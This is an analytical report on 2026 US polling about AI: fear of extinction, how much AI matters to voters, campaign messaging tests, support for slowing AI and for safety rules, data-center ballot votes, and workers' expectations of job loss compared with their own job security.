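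The data do not support the claim that Americans rank extinction by AI above other harms. Even those who call it likely don't seem to treat it as urgent. Only 6% of the voters in Jain's poll named AI among their two most important issues. Of the 27% who thought extinction likely, nearly all (25% of all voters) did not name AI.

### Whether the fear has grown

Phone polls from two organizations, which used similar questions, suggest a large increase over the past decade. Monmouth found that 44% of Americans in 2015 were worried that AI could threaten the existence of the human race, and 55% in January 2023. Quinnipiac's 73% would continue the rise, though its question is about future systems and human survival, and Monmouth's 2023 result was imprecise.

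The trend is less steady in YouGov's online surveys. The share who were very or somewhat concerned fell from 46% in April 2023 to 43% that November (YouGov, 2023). A survey of 1,110 adults with the same wording found 36% at the end of 2024, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*. Concern has since risen again, but only among liberals. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that it rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026 among liberals, and went from 45% to 44% among conservatives. As with general concern about AI, the change of president probably contributed.

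The partisan gap is smaller in some polls. In the Politico survey, 70% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 60% of Trump voters, even though Trump had dismissed the warnings. The two groups were equally likely to call the destruction of humanity almost certain.

People who know AI well appear to be at least as worried about it as other people. In the 2024 survey, 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned that it would end the human race, 13 points more than the public as a whole. In 2023, YouGov found that 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned, compared with 37% of people who never used them. These gaps may be inflated, because opt-in respondents who say yes to everything will claim both expertise and concern. When YouGov asked whether *a technology* would end the human race, without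 naming AI, 43% of people who had ever worked in the technology industry were concerned, compared with 41% of everyone else.

### A before-and-after test at Harvard

If many people have no settled estimate, hearing the arguments might change their answer. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, tested this on a small scale at Harvard University on March 11, 2026. Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, part of the AI safety community, and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He argued for about 13 minutes that sufficiently advanced AI would threaten humanity with extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

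In surveys before and after the event, attendees estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, assuming that nobody outside the AI companies did much to stop them. They chose among seven ranges, from "under 5%" to "above 95%". The researchers could match the before and after answers of 89 of the roughly 180 people present.

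The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. The size of this jump is partly an effect of the wide ranges, since a few people crossing a boundary can move the median from one range to the next. The mean, calculated from the middle of each range, rose less, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 gave a higher one and 6 gave a lower one. If the 35 who changed their answer had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least this lopsided in favor of higher estimates would occur about once in 17,000 tries.

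Newcomers to the subject changed their estimates most. Among the 15 who had heard a little about it before, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it, for an average increase of 12 points. The average increase was 10 points among people with moderate familiarity and 3 points among those who had heard a great deal. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it, but ten people are too few to support a conclusion about experts. The groups had started with similar estimates, so the difference arose during the evening.

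The audience had chosen to attend a talk based on a book whose title predicts everyone's death, and was far from typical even before Soares spoke. In the first survey, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, the wording of the 2023 researchers' statement. In a July 2023 national poll of 1,001 voters, 70% agreed with the same sentence, as did about 40% of Harvard undergraduates surveyed in 2024. People who come to such a talk may be unusually open to its argument. Those who think the idea absurd probably stayed at home, and the talk might have made them more skeptical if they had come.

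Self-selection may have continued during the event. Forty people answered only the first survey, and if the unconvinced were more likely to leave early or ignore the second one, the matched answers overstate the effect. Attendees could also tell what the speaker hoped for, although the survey was anonymous. There was no comparison group that answered twice without hearing the talk, and no later survey to check whether the new estimates lasted a week. The researchers had a stake in the result, since Soares gave the talk and Kestin moderated it. The study is decent evidence that an hour of argument can raise interested newcomers' estimates immediately afterward. Predicting the effect on the general public would require random samples of people who had not sought out the subject.

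## How much AI matters to people, and what they want done

Salience is how important an issue is to people compared with other issues, so an issue can worry almost everyone and still have low salience. If every adult in a country feared AI but feared losing their home slightly more, all of them would tell a pollster they were concerned about AI, but none would name it as the country's most important problem.

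In September 2026, 73% of US adults told Quinnipiac they were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. But in Gallup's *Most Important Problem* series that month, where people answer in their own words, only 1% named the advancement of computers and technology. The figure was also 1% in August, before the researchers' warnings made the news, and in October, after them. In October, 26% named the government and 17% named inflation. Gallup has no separate category for AI, so some of the 1% may have meant something else, and some people who worry about AI taking jobs may have answered "unemployment".

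People may care about an issue even if it gets a low figure on this kind of question. In Pew Research Center's *As the 2026 midterms approach, economy is front and center* (2026), healthcare made up only 5% of registered voters' answers about the issues in the election. Yet Saad (2026), in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, reports that healthcare was among voters' leading priorities in October, along with the economy and the Iran war.

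### Where "29th out of 39" came from

Two findings that circulated widely in 2026 were that AI ranked 29th out of 39 issues in importance to American voters, and that it had risen in importance more than any other issue in a year. Both come from one slide in *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026), a deck that David Shor's polling firm, Blue Rose Research, published in March.

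Writers tended to stress AI's rise in salience over its rank. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* reported both but led with AI overtaking guns, climate change and abortion. The technology writer Jasmine Sun wrote in *AI populism's warning shots* (jasmi.news, 2026) that AI was rising in salience faster than any other issue, but didn't mention that it ranked 29th.

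The slide is weak evidence for either finding. Blue Rose gives no sample size for the ranking, and the firm's other results come from opt-in web panels. An issue near the bottom of a list also has more room to rise than the cost of living, which was probably near the top already. AI's rank depends on how the pollster divides the list. Blue Rose counted gas prices and child care as separate issues, and each further split of household costs can lower AI's rank by one place.

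*Polling as Propaganda* (2026), by the technology policy think tank ITIF, calls the deck a Democratic messaging document because the deck's last slide identifies the rhetoric about AI that most increases support for Democrats. That is a good reason to read the firm's question wording carefully, but a weaker reason to doubt the 29th-place ranking, since a firm trying to persuade candidates to campaign on AI would be unlikely to invent such a low rank.

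### Readings around the midterms

Politicians took up the issue during the year. In April, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional staffers which three issues would matter most to voters in November, and 6% named AI or data centers, the warehouses of computers that run AI. By September, candidates in 40% of races listed AI and data centers as an issue on their websites, according to a Washington Post count reported in Gizmodo's *Report on candidates for office finds AI is more talked about*.

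Polls around the election appear to contradict each other. In an October NBC News poll, 3% of voters called AI data centers the most important issue facing the country. After the vote, Brent Buchanan of Cygnal, a Republican polling firm, reported that AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1% (Mills, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, 2026). But more than half of voters told exit pollsters that data centers were a major factor (CBS News, *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections*, 2026).

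| Poll, 2026 | What people answered | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup, October | Technology is the country's most important problem | 1% |
| NBC News, October, in Reason | AI data centers are the most important issue | 3% |
| Cygnal, November, in Mills | AI drove their vote | 1% |
| Exit polls, November, in CBS News | AI data centers were a major factor in their vote | Over half |

These results are compatible, because a voter can name many major factors but only one most important issue. The exit poll question also included data centers, which some voters might not otherwise have thought of. In any case, the top issues were far ahead. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten voters named the economy as the most important issue and about three in ten named the state of democracy.

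*It was a data center election after all* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, argues that the low figures understate the issue. Almost nobody would have named data centers in 2024, so 3% is a real increase. Voters' main objection to data centers is that they might raise electricity prices, so some of the anger may show up in polls as concern about the cost of living. The second argument is plausible, but the anger it adds is less about AI, since people would probably object just as much if an aluminum smelter had raised their electricity bills.

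### A test of 18 messages

Salience matters to campaigners because politicians respond most to issues that voters rank highly. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, cite research showing that when an issue has low salience, elites and institutions shape policy more than the public does. In June 2025 they surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland), who ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. The researchers consider themselves part of the AI safety community and wanted to know which messages about AI might move people to act.

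They wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. They wanted to find out which messages would make people most likely to take an action such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. On October 20 and 21, 2025, they showed the messages to 1,063 Americans from online panels. Each respondent answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages each time, and so saw each message about three times.

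In its simplest form, this method gives each message a score of

(times chosen as most compelling − times chosen as least compelling) / times shown.

Each message appeared about 3,500 times in the survey. If respondents had chosen one of them as most compelling 1,200 times and as least compelling 500 times, its score would be 0.20. Respondents choose one message of each kind in every question, so the scores of all the messages must average about zero. Some theme therefore has to come first and another last, whether all 18 messages are persuasive or none are.

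Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Those about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well, and those about existential risk came last, behind inequality and mental health. Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the strength of the jobs messages to inflation and rising living costs, which made losing work feel like an immediate danger. The messages about children performed consistently however they were worded. In focus groups, people repeatedly brought up Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers whose suicides news reports had linked to chatbots.

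Trippenbach and colleagues draw on psychology to explain why existential risk came last. People push away reminders of death. They underestimate exponential growth, so a story about AI rapidly improving itself seems unrealistic. They also engage more readily with dangers that resemble something in their own lives, which an AI takeover does not. The researchers acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that these mechanisms apply to AI. A simpler possibility is that a petition may seem like a sensible response to a chatbot that harms children but too weak a response to the end of the world, so even a frightened person might choose the message about children.

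According to the paper's abstract, existential risk did worst in every demographic group, but the detailed results put it fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Each theme also had only three messages, so a single message could strongly affect its score. One about an AI therapist that made its user doubt reality lowered the score of the mental health theme, which would otherwise have been about zero. A badly written message about extinction could have had a similar effect on the existential risk theme.

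People in the focus groups cared a lot about jobs but rarely connected the risk to their own job with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Blue Rose's experiments are more encouraging for campaigners. The firm tested more than 1,000 political videos between January 2025 and March 2026, and populist ones about AI increased support for Democrats more than videos on other topics. Its example of a populist video promises a new job to anyone who loses one to AI. These results don't show that viewers would organize for a law.

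Trippenbach and colleagues argue that safety campaigners should instead start by talking about jobs and children, then direct the resulting demand toward safety tests before release, independent audits and liability rules, which could also reduce catastrophic risks. They admit that lawmakers might stop at something smaller, such as age limits for chatbots. The test supports starting with those subjects, but it provides no evidence that laws prompted by harm to children would later protect anyone from a catastrophe.

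### Slowing down, safety standards and trust

Few Americans rank AI as their top issue, but most have a view on what should happen to it, and the most common view is that it should slow down. In the September Quinnipiac University Poll, 47% wanted American AI companies to slow down and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful AI systems until someone could evaluate their safety. The second option was a conditional pause, so the 30% were not necessarily asking for a permanent ban. CBS News also found that month that Americans favored slowing development but not stopping it. They were optimistic about AI's scientific advances, which may be one reason they didn't want to stop it.

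*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes the AP-NORC poll, which questioned a probability sample of 2,140 adults from September 24 to 28. 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, a quarter thought the pace was about right, and 8% thought it was too slow. The alarming news that month doesn't seem to have produced the majority, since Pew had found almost the same share in February. Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) said "too quickly".

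Support for safety rules is even broader. In Quinnipiac's poll, 91% considered it important for the country to establish guardrails for AI, including 74% who considered it very important. And 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, while 9% opposed it.

People have little confidence in those who would carry this out. In a Quinnipiac poll, 24% said they had some or a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies, while 74% had little or none, including 45% who had none. Opinion was more evenly divided in Trippenbach and colleagues' five-country survey, where 42% thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind and 33% thought they did. That survey took place more than a year earlier and asked about developers in general.

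Americans do not trust the political parties much more. AP-NORC found that 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. In July, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 51% agreed with neither party on AI policy. This may help explain why widespread support for rules has had little effect on how people vote. A voter who wants stricter rules but expects neither party to write good ones has little reason to choose a candidate over the issue.

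### Whether support survives a price

People can support safeguards in a survey without giving anything up. When AP-NORC asked adults about government priorities, about eight in ten wanted the government to give high priority to protecting workers and keeping AI under human control. Respondents could also give high priority to technological innovation, and they did not have to choose between it and the safeguards.

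Quinnipiac did include a tradeoff in its question about independent standards, asking whether people supported them "even if it slows down AI development". But 77% of the same respondents wanted companies to slow down or stop anyway, so most respondents would have seen slower development as a benefit. The useful test is the other 23%, who chose a different answer about pace or gave none. Even if everyone in the 77% supported standards, nine points of the 86% total support must have come from this group. So roughly two in five or more of them accepted standards that might slow AI down, though they had not asked for a slowdown.

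In March, Blue Rose asked 6,594 people to choose between two priorities for the government. One was to help workers who lose their jobs to AI, even if that limited technology companies' profits. The other was to encourage innovation so that America outcompetes the world, even if companies profited while eliminating American jobs. Respondents preferred the first by 58% to 20%, and Trump voters also preferred it, by 50% to 24%. However, the wording favored the first option, because choosing the second meant accepting the loss of American jobs.

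The burden in that question would also fall mostly on other people. When Blue Rose asked who should pay for a program to protect workers, 49% chose a tax on the companies that profit most from AI and 27% chose a tax on fortunes above $50 million. Few respondents would have had to pay either tax. A better test would ask whether people would pay more for the software they use, or wait longer for a new medicine, in exchange for stricter safety rules. Without such questions, the polls show that Americans want AI companies to pay for safety, but provide little evidence of what Americans would give up for it themselves.

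### Votes on data centers

Behavior is harder to dismiss than a survey answer, and the clearest behavior concerns data centers. Jones (2026), in *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, reports that seven in ten Americans opposed the construction of one in their area, including 48% who were strongly opposed. In November, voters had the chance to act on this in 41 local ballot contests, and according to Mills the side opposed to development won 40 of them. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or objected to data centers and rejected 13 that would have helped builders. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters turned down a review requirement that would have covered data centers and other developments. (Reason, writing the day after the election, counted two losses.)

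A town that votes to block a data center may give up jobs and investment. Sun describes a meeting in Indiana where a local councilman promised that a data center he had approved would create 300 jobs over three years, and the audience kept booing. But blocking a data center also has benefits for the people nearby. The Daily Signal cites a January Pew poll in which 38% said data centers were mostly bad for home energy costs and 6% said mostly good. For the environment, the figures were 39% and 4%. A resident who fears higher bills or a strain on the water supply can vote against a data center without having any opinion about AI.

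Some opponents of data centers seem to have had AI in mind. In Buchanan's focus groups, people called data centers "soulless" and complained that almost nobody worked in them, and some wondered whether they would expand surveillance. When they learned that data centers support GPS navigation and Netflix, some replied that those already worked fine. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, heard more about a world changing too fast and slipping out of people's control than about any particular use of AI. Sun suggests that most people have no influence over AI companies, so they use whatever leverage they can find, such as a town's power to refuse a building permit. But focus groups and a consultant's impressions can't establish how common these motives were.

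Opinion about data centers is also less settled than the ballot results suggest. *What do people know about data centers?* (Plautz and Marshall, 2026) reports that people's views changed in a February 2026 Politico poll when the question linked the projects to President Trump. By November the opposition crossed party lines. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas among the places that had voted for restrictions.

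The effect on races between candidates is harder to establish. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that Democrats who took a hard line on data centers won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026) describes a poll for Climate Power, an advocacy group, that gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on the issue among battleground voters. Chow's *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (2026) reports that political groups friendly to the AI industry struggled to turn their spending into victories.

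But Democrats did well across the country that year for many reasons, and those who ran ads about data centers tended to do worse than those who didn't. Reason suggests that candidates in both parties had turned against data centers, which made it hard for Democrats to stand out. Campaigns may also have run these ads mainly in races they were already losing.

Most Republican voters told exit pollsters that they did not want a new data center in their area. Where the question was on the ballot by itself, they could vote against data centers without abandoning their party. In the races for Congress and governor, where opposing data centers could mean voting against their party, they mostly voted Republican anyway.

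## Job loss in the country and in one's own job

Most Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country, but fewer than one worker in five expects to lose their own job to it soon. Societal risk is what people expect AI to do to the country, and personal risk is what they expect it to do to them.

In June 2026, Pew Research Center asked adults how AI would affect the number of jobs in the United States over the next 20 years. Fewer jobs were expected by 71%, little difference by 10% and more jobs by 5%. In February, Gallup asked workers how likely it was that new technology, automation, robots or AI would eliminate their current job within five years. *‘I don’t need help’* (O'Brien and Sanders, 2026) reports that 18% called this very or somewhat likely. *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do* (Makridis) gives a figure of roughly 19% for early 2026.

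Such numbers could come from workers who judge their own position accurately. Some people may also think job loss will happen only to others, which is a common reading of the numbers.

### How both expectations have changed

In Pew's surveys, the share of people who expected fewer jobs in the country rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026. It rose most among adults under 30, from 61% to 73%. People aged 65 and over remained the least pessimistic, at 63%.

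Gallup's figure for workers' own jobs rose from 15% in 2025 to 18% in 2026. The 2026 survey covered 23,717 workers and had a margin of error of ±0.9 points. If the 2025 survey was about as large, chance probably doesn't explain the rise, even with the margins doubled. Some workers who still think their job is safe have also become less sure. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Americans are using AI at work* reports that half of workers in 2025 called losing their job to technology "not at all likely", down from about six in ten in 2023.

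Gallup has also asked workers since 2017 whether they worry that technology could make their job obsolete. The share who worry stayed fairly flat until 2021, when it was 15%, and rose to 22% in 2023 (Marketplace, 2023). *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports 27% in 2026, up seven points from a year earlier. The 27% is higher than the 18% partly because it measures worry rather than likelihood.

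The contrast between the country and one's own job is older than ChatGPT. In its 2017 survey with Northeastern University, Gallup found that 73% of workers expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it created, while 23% were very or somewhat worried about losing their own. These numbers resemble recent ones, but people were thinking of different jobs. Of those who expected a net loss, 62% thought construction and manufacturing jobs would be among the first to go, and only 9% said the same of jobs in law and public policy.

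### How both answers can be right

An invented example shows how most workers can feel safe while expecting large losses overall. Suppose that 18% of workers put their own risk of losing their job to AI within five years at 60%, and the other 82% put theirs at 5%. Everyone in the larger group would honestly call the loss of their job unlikely. The share of jobs that all these workers jointly expect to disappear is

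0.18 × 60% + 0.82 × 5% = 10.8% + 4.1% ≈ 15%.

If 15% of jobs were lost and too few new ones replaced them, the country would have fewer jobs. A worker with a 5% risk of losing their job could therefore tell Pew that they expected fewer jobs and tell Gallup that their own was safe, without contradicting themselves.

Pew also asked about 20 years rather than five. If the risk to each job stayed the same in every five-year period, a 5% risk would grow to 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%, over 20 years, and a 60% risk would grow to about 97%. The risks to workers' own jobs would then add up to an expected loss of about a third of today's jobs, though 82% of workers could still say that their own job probably would not disappear.

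Gallup's respondents answered in words, so the probabilities they had in mind are unknown. If the 18% meant a 30% risk and everyone else meant no risk, respondents as a group would expect to lose only about 5% of their jobs. But Pew's question sets no minimum size for the decline, so someone who expects even a small one can answer "fewer jobs".

The two organizations also surveyed different populations. Pew's sample includes retired people, who have no job to lose, and students, who may fear never finding one. Gallup's includes only people who work for an organization. A 62-year-old worker can reasonably expect AI to eliminate many jobs by 2046, but not their own.

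The number of jobs can also fall without anyone losing one, if employers hire fewer graduates or don't replace people who retire. But Gallup's question covers robots and other technology as well as AI, which should make people more likely to say their job is at risk.

More people see a risk to their own jobs when surveys ask about the longer term. Pew Research Center's *U.S. Workers Are More Worried Than Hopeful About Future AI Use* (2025) reports that 32% of American workers surveyed in October 2024 expected AI at work to lead to fewer job opportunities for them in the long run, while 31% expected little difference and 6% expected more opportunities. Pew did not ask the 17% who had heard nothing about AI in the workplace, and among those it did ask, about 39% expected fewer opportunities.

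### Asking about both in the same survey

A fairer comparison uses the same people's answers to similar questions about the country and about themselves. In December 2022, the Pew Research Center asked adults how much AI in the workplace would affect workers generally, and them personally, over the next 20 years. *AI in Hiring and Evaluating Workers* (2023) reports that 62% expected a major impact on workers generally and 28% on themselves. Some of that gap comes from people without jobs. In *Substance or Spectacle?* (2026), written for the Phoenix Center, an American think tank, Ford used the same data but counted only employed people with a definite opinion. Of these, 71% expected a major impact on workers generally and 40% on themselves.

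| Survey | The country | Oneself |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 2017, workers | 73% expect AI to eliminate more jobs than it creates | 23% worry about losing their own job |
| Pew, December 2022, workers, in Ford | 71% expect a major impact on workers within 20 years | 40% expect a major impact on themselves within 20 years |
| Fox News, March 2026, voters, in O'Brien and Sanders | About 60% expect AI to eliminate more jobs than it creates within five years | At most about 30% of employed voters are concerned about their current job |

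The gap therefore remains when the period and the population are the same, although a "major impact" can be a good one and need not mean losing a job. Gallup's older research also suggests that people don't rate their own risk as low only because the question covers a short period. When Gallup asked about the next 20 years, 72% still thought they were unlikely to lose their job to new technology.

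The gap varies by country. *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) surveyed 8,234 adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India, with support from Google DeepMind. British and American workers expected AI to be worse for society than for themselves, but Danish and Indian workers expected the reverse. Overall, 37% of workers thought AI was at least somewhat likely to replace them within ten years, and white-collar workers were more likely to think so than manual and service workers.

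If people naturally exempted themselves from bad news, one would expect the same pattern in all four countries. The differences between countries are only weak evidence against such a tendency, because the measures covered more than job loss. Jacobs's measure of societal risk included national politics, for instance, and the measure of personal risk included large changes to a job as well as its disappearance. The Indian sample was also disproportionately urban and educated.

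### What would show over-optimism

Ford argues that the gap alone can't show that workers are too optimistic about their own jobs, because nobody knows how likely they are to lose them. If AI eliminated 15% of jobs, nearly all of them in a fifth of occupations, most workers would be right to think that their own risk was below average. To show that workers are too optimistic, a researcher would need something to compare their estimates with.

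A survey could ask workers for two percentages: the chance that AI will eliminate their own job within ten years, and the share of all jobs it will eliminate in that time. If a representative sample of workers gave average answers of 10% for their own job and 30% for all jobs, the two estimates could not both be right. Collecting such estimates is feasible, since the economists Golin and Rauh measured how likely American workers think they are to lose their job to automation in *The Impact of Fear of Automation*.

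But a mismatch wouldn't show whether workers were too hopeful about themselves or too gloomy about the country. In *The End of Work Feels Near*, Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) found that a majority of respondents in the United States and Germany saw digital technology and automation as a major threat to overall employment, while a quarter were concerned about their own prospects. Reading scientific findings, including that automation had not reduced overall employment, made respondents less concerned. Judging by the research available at the time, some had been too pessimistic. But that research was mostly about older technology, so it can't show whether they would be too pessimistic about AI now.

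In *Automatability of Occupations, Workers’ Labor-Market Expectations, and Willingness to Train*, Lergetporer, Wedel and Werner (2023) asked 3,012 German workers in the spring of 2022 what percentage of the core tasks in their occupation a machine could do. They compared the answers with a database in which experts had judged, task by task, what existing technology could fully automate.

About two-thirds of workers (67.5%) guessed too low, 21.4% guessed too high, and 11.1% came within five percentage points. The error was largest where automation was most feasible. In occupations where machines could do at least half of the core tasks, the median worker guessed 30%, while the median expert rating was 75%. In the other occupations, the median guess was 20% and the median rating was 25%.

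This is better evidence of misplaced confidence than the gap between 71% and 18%, but it concerns tasks rather than jobs. If software takes over half of an accountant's work, the accountant may keep the job and do more of the other half. The ratings also reflected the technology of 2019, so they are a poor guide to what AI can do now.

The German workers' mistake may not have been specific to their own jobs, either. Workers in very different occupations gave similar guesses, which suggests that many had little idea what machines could do. People misjudge other occupations too. In *Predicting the Future of Work*, 4,388 respondents assessed 542 occupations, and their views only partly matched expert predictions. They relied heavily on an occupation's prestige, which was often misleading. A direct test of whether people exempt themselves would compare, for example, bookkeepers' estimates for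 bookkeeping with those of outsiders and experts. If the bookkeepers' estimates were consistently the lowest, wishful thinking would be a plausible explanation.

The most convincing test would be to record each worker's estimate of their risk of losing their job to AI, then check several years later how many had lost it that way. If 15% of the workers who had put their risk at 5% lost their jobs to AI, those workers would have been too optimistic as a group. Gallup interviews many of the same workers repeatedly, so it could eventually run such a test.

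### Frequent AI users and their managers

Makridis describes four rounds of interviews, conducted between 2023 and early 2026, that Gallup used to study who fears losing their job and how that fear changes. In most rounds, roughly 3% to 4% of workers said technology was *very* likely to eliminate their job within five years. Workers who used AI daily or several times a week were more than twice as likely to say so as those who used it a few times a month or a few times a year. The gap was widest in 2024, at 6.7 percentage points.

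Makridis suggests that a tool that speeds up a task can make people wonder whether their employer still needs them. O'Brien and Sanders interviewed Scott Segal, a 53-year-old social worker in Virginia who regularly uses AI to find healthcare resources for patients and believes it could soon replace him. He has planned an alternative business, escorting patients between appointments. But Gene Walinski, a 70-year-old Home Depot employee who consults an AI assistant about once an hour, is "not at all worried" about his job, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

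Frequent users may have jobs that AI threatens more. Gallup found that workers were more afraid in occupations where AI could do a larger share of the tasks, and this gap began to widen in early 2026. But Pew Research Center (2023) found that workers in the industries most exposed to AI were less concerned about its effect on them. Those workers may have changed their minds as AI improved, but the surveys also differed, since Pew compared industries rather than occupations and asked about AI's impact rather than job loss.

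Ford found a similar pattern in the 2022 data. Among workers who expected AI to have a major impact on workers generally, 59% of heavy AI users also expected a major impact on themselves, compared with 49% of light users. Ford concludes that inexperience keeps personal concern low and that the gap between the two expectations will close as more people use AI. The data are weak evidence for that forecast. Pew conducted the survey only weeks after ChatGPT's release and classed 35% of the workers as heavy users, so most heavy users can't have had long experience with chatbots. Ford also acknowledges that people may use AI more because they already connect it with their own work.

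Management appears to affect how much using AI worries workers. Gallup found that workers who often used AI were more likely to fear losing their jobs than those who seldom did. This gap was 6.8 percentage points smaller among workers who gave the highest rating for feeling respected than among those who gave a lower rating, and 11.1 points smaller among those who felt their organization cared about their wellbeing. Management made little difference to the fears of workers who seldom used AI.

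The results held when Gallup compared each worker with the same worker at other times. That rules out explanations based on stable traits, such as a gloomy temperament, but a single event could still affect several answers at once. For example, a layoff announcement could make employees feel both less respected and less secure. Gallup sells training for managers, so it has an interest in finding that managers matter.

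Makridis compares the 6.8-point effect with the 19% of workers who fear losing their job. Even if the effect is real, this comparison overstates it for the workforce as a whole, because only about three in ten workers use AI frequently. If better management lowered fear by 6.8 points among all frequent users and nobody else, the national figure would fall by about two points, from 19% to 17%.

Fear of losing a job to AI also tends to accompany other problems at work. When workers thought their job was at least somewhat likely to disappear, their job satisfaction was 0.19 standard deviations lower than when the same people had no such concern, and their burnout was 0.18 standard deviations higher. They were also 4.1 percentage points more likely to be looking for another job. The fear may cause some of this, but exhausted workers may also be more pessimistic about their prospects.

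### Job losses so far

Few workers say they have lost a job to AI. The sociologist Jeffrey Dixon commissioned a YouGov survey of 1,250 employed Americans in July and August 2026. Fortune's *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (2026) reports that about 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023. About 6% had found a job that did not exist before AI, and about 9% had received a promotion they connected with AI.

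The 3% could be too low or too high. Dixon surveyed only people with jobs, which leaves out anyone who lost one to AI and was still out of work. But YouGov's panel is opt-in, and careless respondents can noticeably inflate such a small figure. Workers may also not know why they lost their jobs.

In early 2026, Gallup asked people who were out of work because of a layoff to explain the main reason for it in their own words, and 1% named AI or automation. But Dixon notes that AI was reportedly a leading reason for many layoffs in 2026. Employers and employees may explain the same layoff differently. An employer may prefer citing new technology to admitting weak sales, and an employee may hear only that the company is restructuring.

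Reports from workers at large employers give some reason to suspect a wider effect. Gallup found that among workers at organizations with at least 10,000 employees that had adopted AI, 33% said their employer was reducing its workforce and 30% said it was expanding. At organizations of that size that had not adopted AI, 23% reported reductions and 36% reported expansion. The two groups of organizations may differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show that AI caused the cuts.

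The workers who fear AI most may not be the ones losing their jobs so far. People Matters, citing Gallup's research, reports that technology workers who used AI at least once a month had a predicted layoff risk of about 6%, compared with 18% for those who used it less. Employers may value people who use AI, or the workers they keep may have had more opportunity to use it. Either way, the risk to someone who ignores AI today may differ from the risk to everyone once AI can do more of the work.

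Workers' fears could still prove correct despite the small number of losses so far, because AI is improving quickly and employers take time to reorganize. But widespread fear is not evidence that the losses will come. Gallup asked about the five years ending in 2031, and Pew asked about the 20 years ending in 2046.

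## What tradespeople and non-technical professionals say about their own work

National polls usually report workers as a single group, so they don't show whether electricians' worries differ from accountants'. A survey from June 2026 separates manual workers from office workers. Ipsos conducted it for Groundwork Collaborative, an advocacy organization that Semafor describes as liberal, and questioned a probability sample of 1,533 Americans aged 18 to 75 who had a job or wanted one.

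Groundwork Collaborative's *AI at Work* (2026) reports that 54% of white-collar workers used AI at work at least once a month, compared with 21% of blue-collar workers. Blue-collar work normally includes warehouse and factory jobs as well as the trades, so the 21% is not specific to tradespeople such as plumbers or electricians.

Both groups were pessimistic about the economy as a whole. Ipsos' *Groundwork Collaborative Survey* (2026) shows that 67% of workers expected AI to make the worker experience worse by eliminating jobs and increasing pressure, while 30% expected it to free up time and help people with harder tasks. Respondents had to choose between these two statements, and the negative one combined two complaints, so someone who expected more pressure but no job losses would still have picked it. Groundwork campaigns on economic inequality, so a high figure for the negative statement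 helps its case. It has also held back more than twenty other questions for later release, including one on whether people worry that the jobs they are qualified for will disappear. But the sample is sound and the question wording is public.

When Ipsos asked employed people about their own jobs, it offered five answers.

| Expected effect of AI on one's own job | Share of employed people |
|---|---|
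| It will replace my job | 6% |
| It will improve my job by helping with some tasks | 34% |
| It will worsen my job by making some tasks harder | 12% |
| It will worsen my job by making it less fulfilling | 12% |
| It won't affect my job | 34% |

Only 30% expected their own job to disappear or get worse. At least about a third of employed people must therefore have expected AI to make work worse across the economy but not for themselves, so the gap between societal and personal risk isn't limited to job loss. The 6% who chose "AI will replace my job" in the Ipsos survey is far below the 18% in Gallup's survey who thought they were likely to lose their job to technology within five years. But the Ipsos statement is stronger than "likely", and respondents could choose milder kinds of harm instead.

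Hope for one's own job rose with education and income. Groundwork Collaborative reports that 46% of college graduates expected AI to improve their job, compared with 19% of people with a high school education. Among those earning more than $100,000, about 40% expected an improvement. (Semafor gives the 19% to people earning under $50,000, but both Groundwork and Ipsos attach it to education.)

The brief is subtitled "Gains at the Top, Pressure for Everyone Else", but its evidence for the gains is stronger than its evidence for the pressure. More than one in five workers earning under $50,000 expected AI to make their job worse, but so did 24% of all workers. Low-paid workers were more likely than high earners to expect AI to replace them (10% compared with 5%), and Black workers were more likely than white workers to expect this (12% compared with 4%). Many less educated workers probably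 expected no effect. Half of the workers who earned under $50,000 and had no degree never used AI at work.

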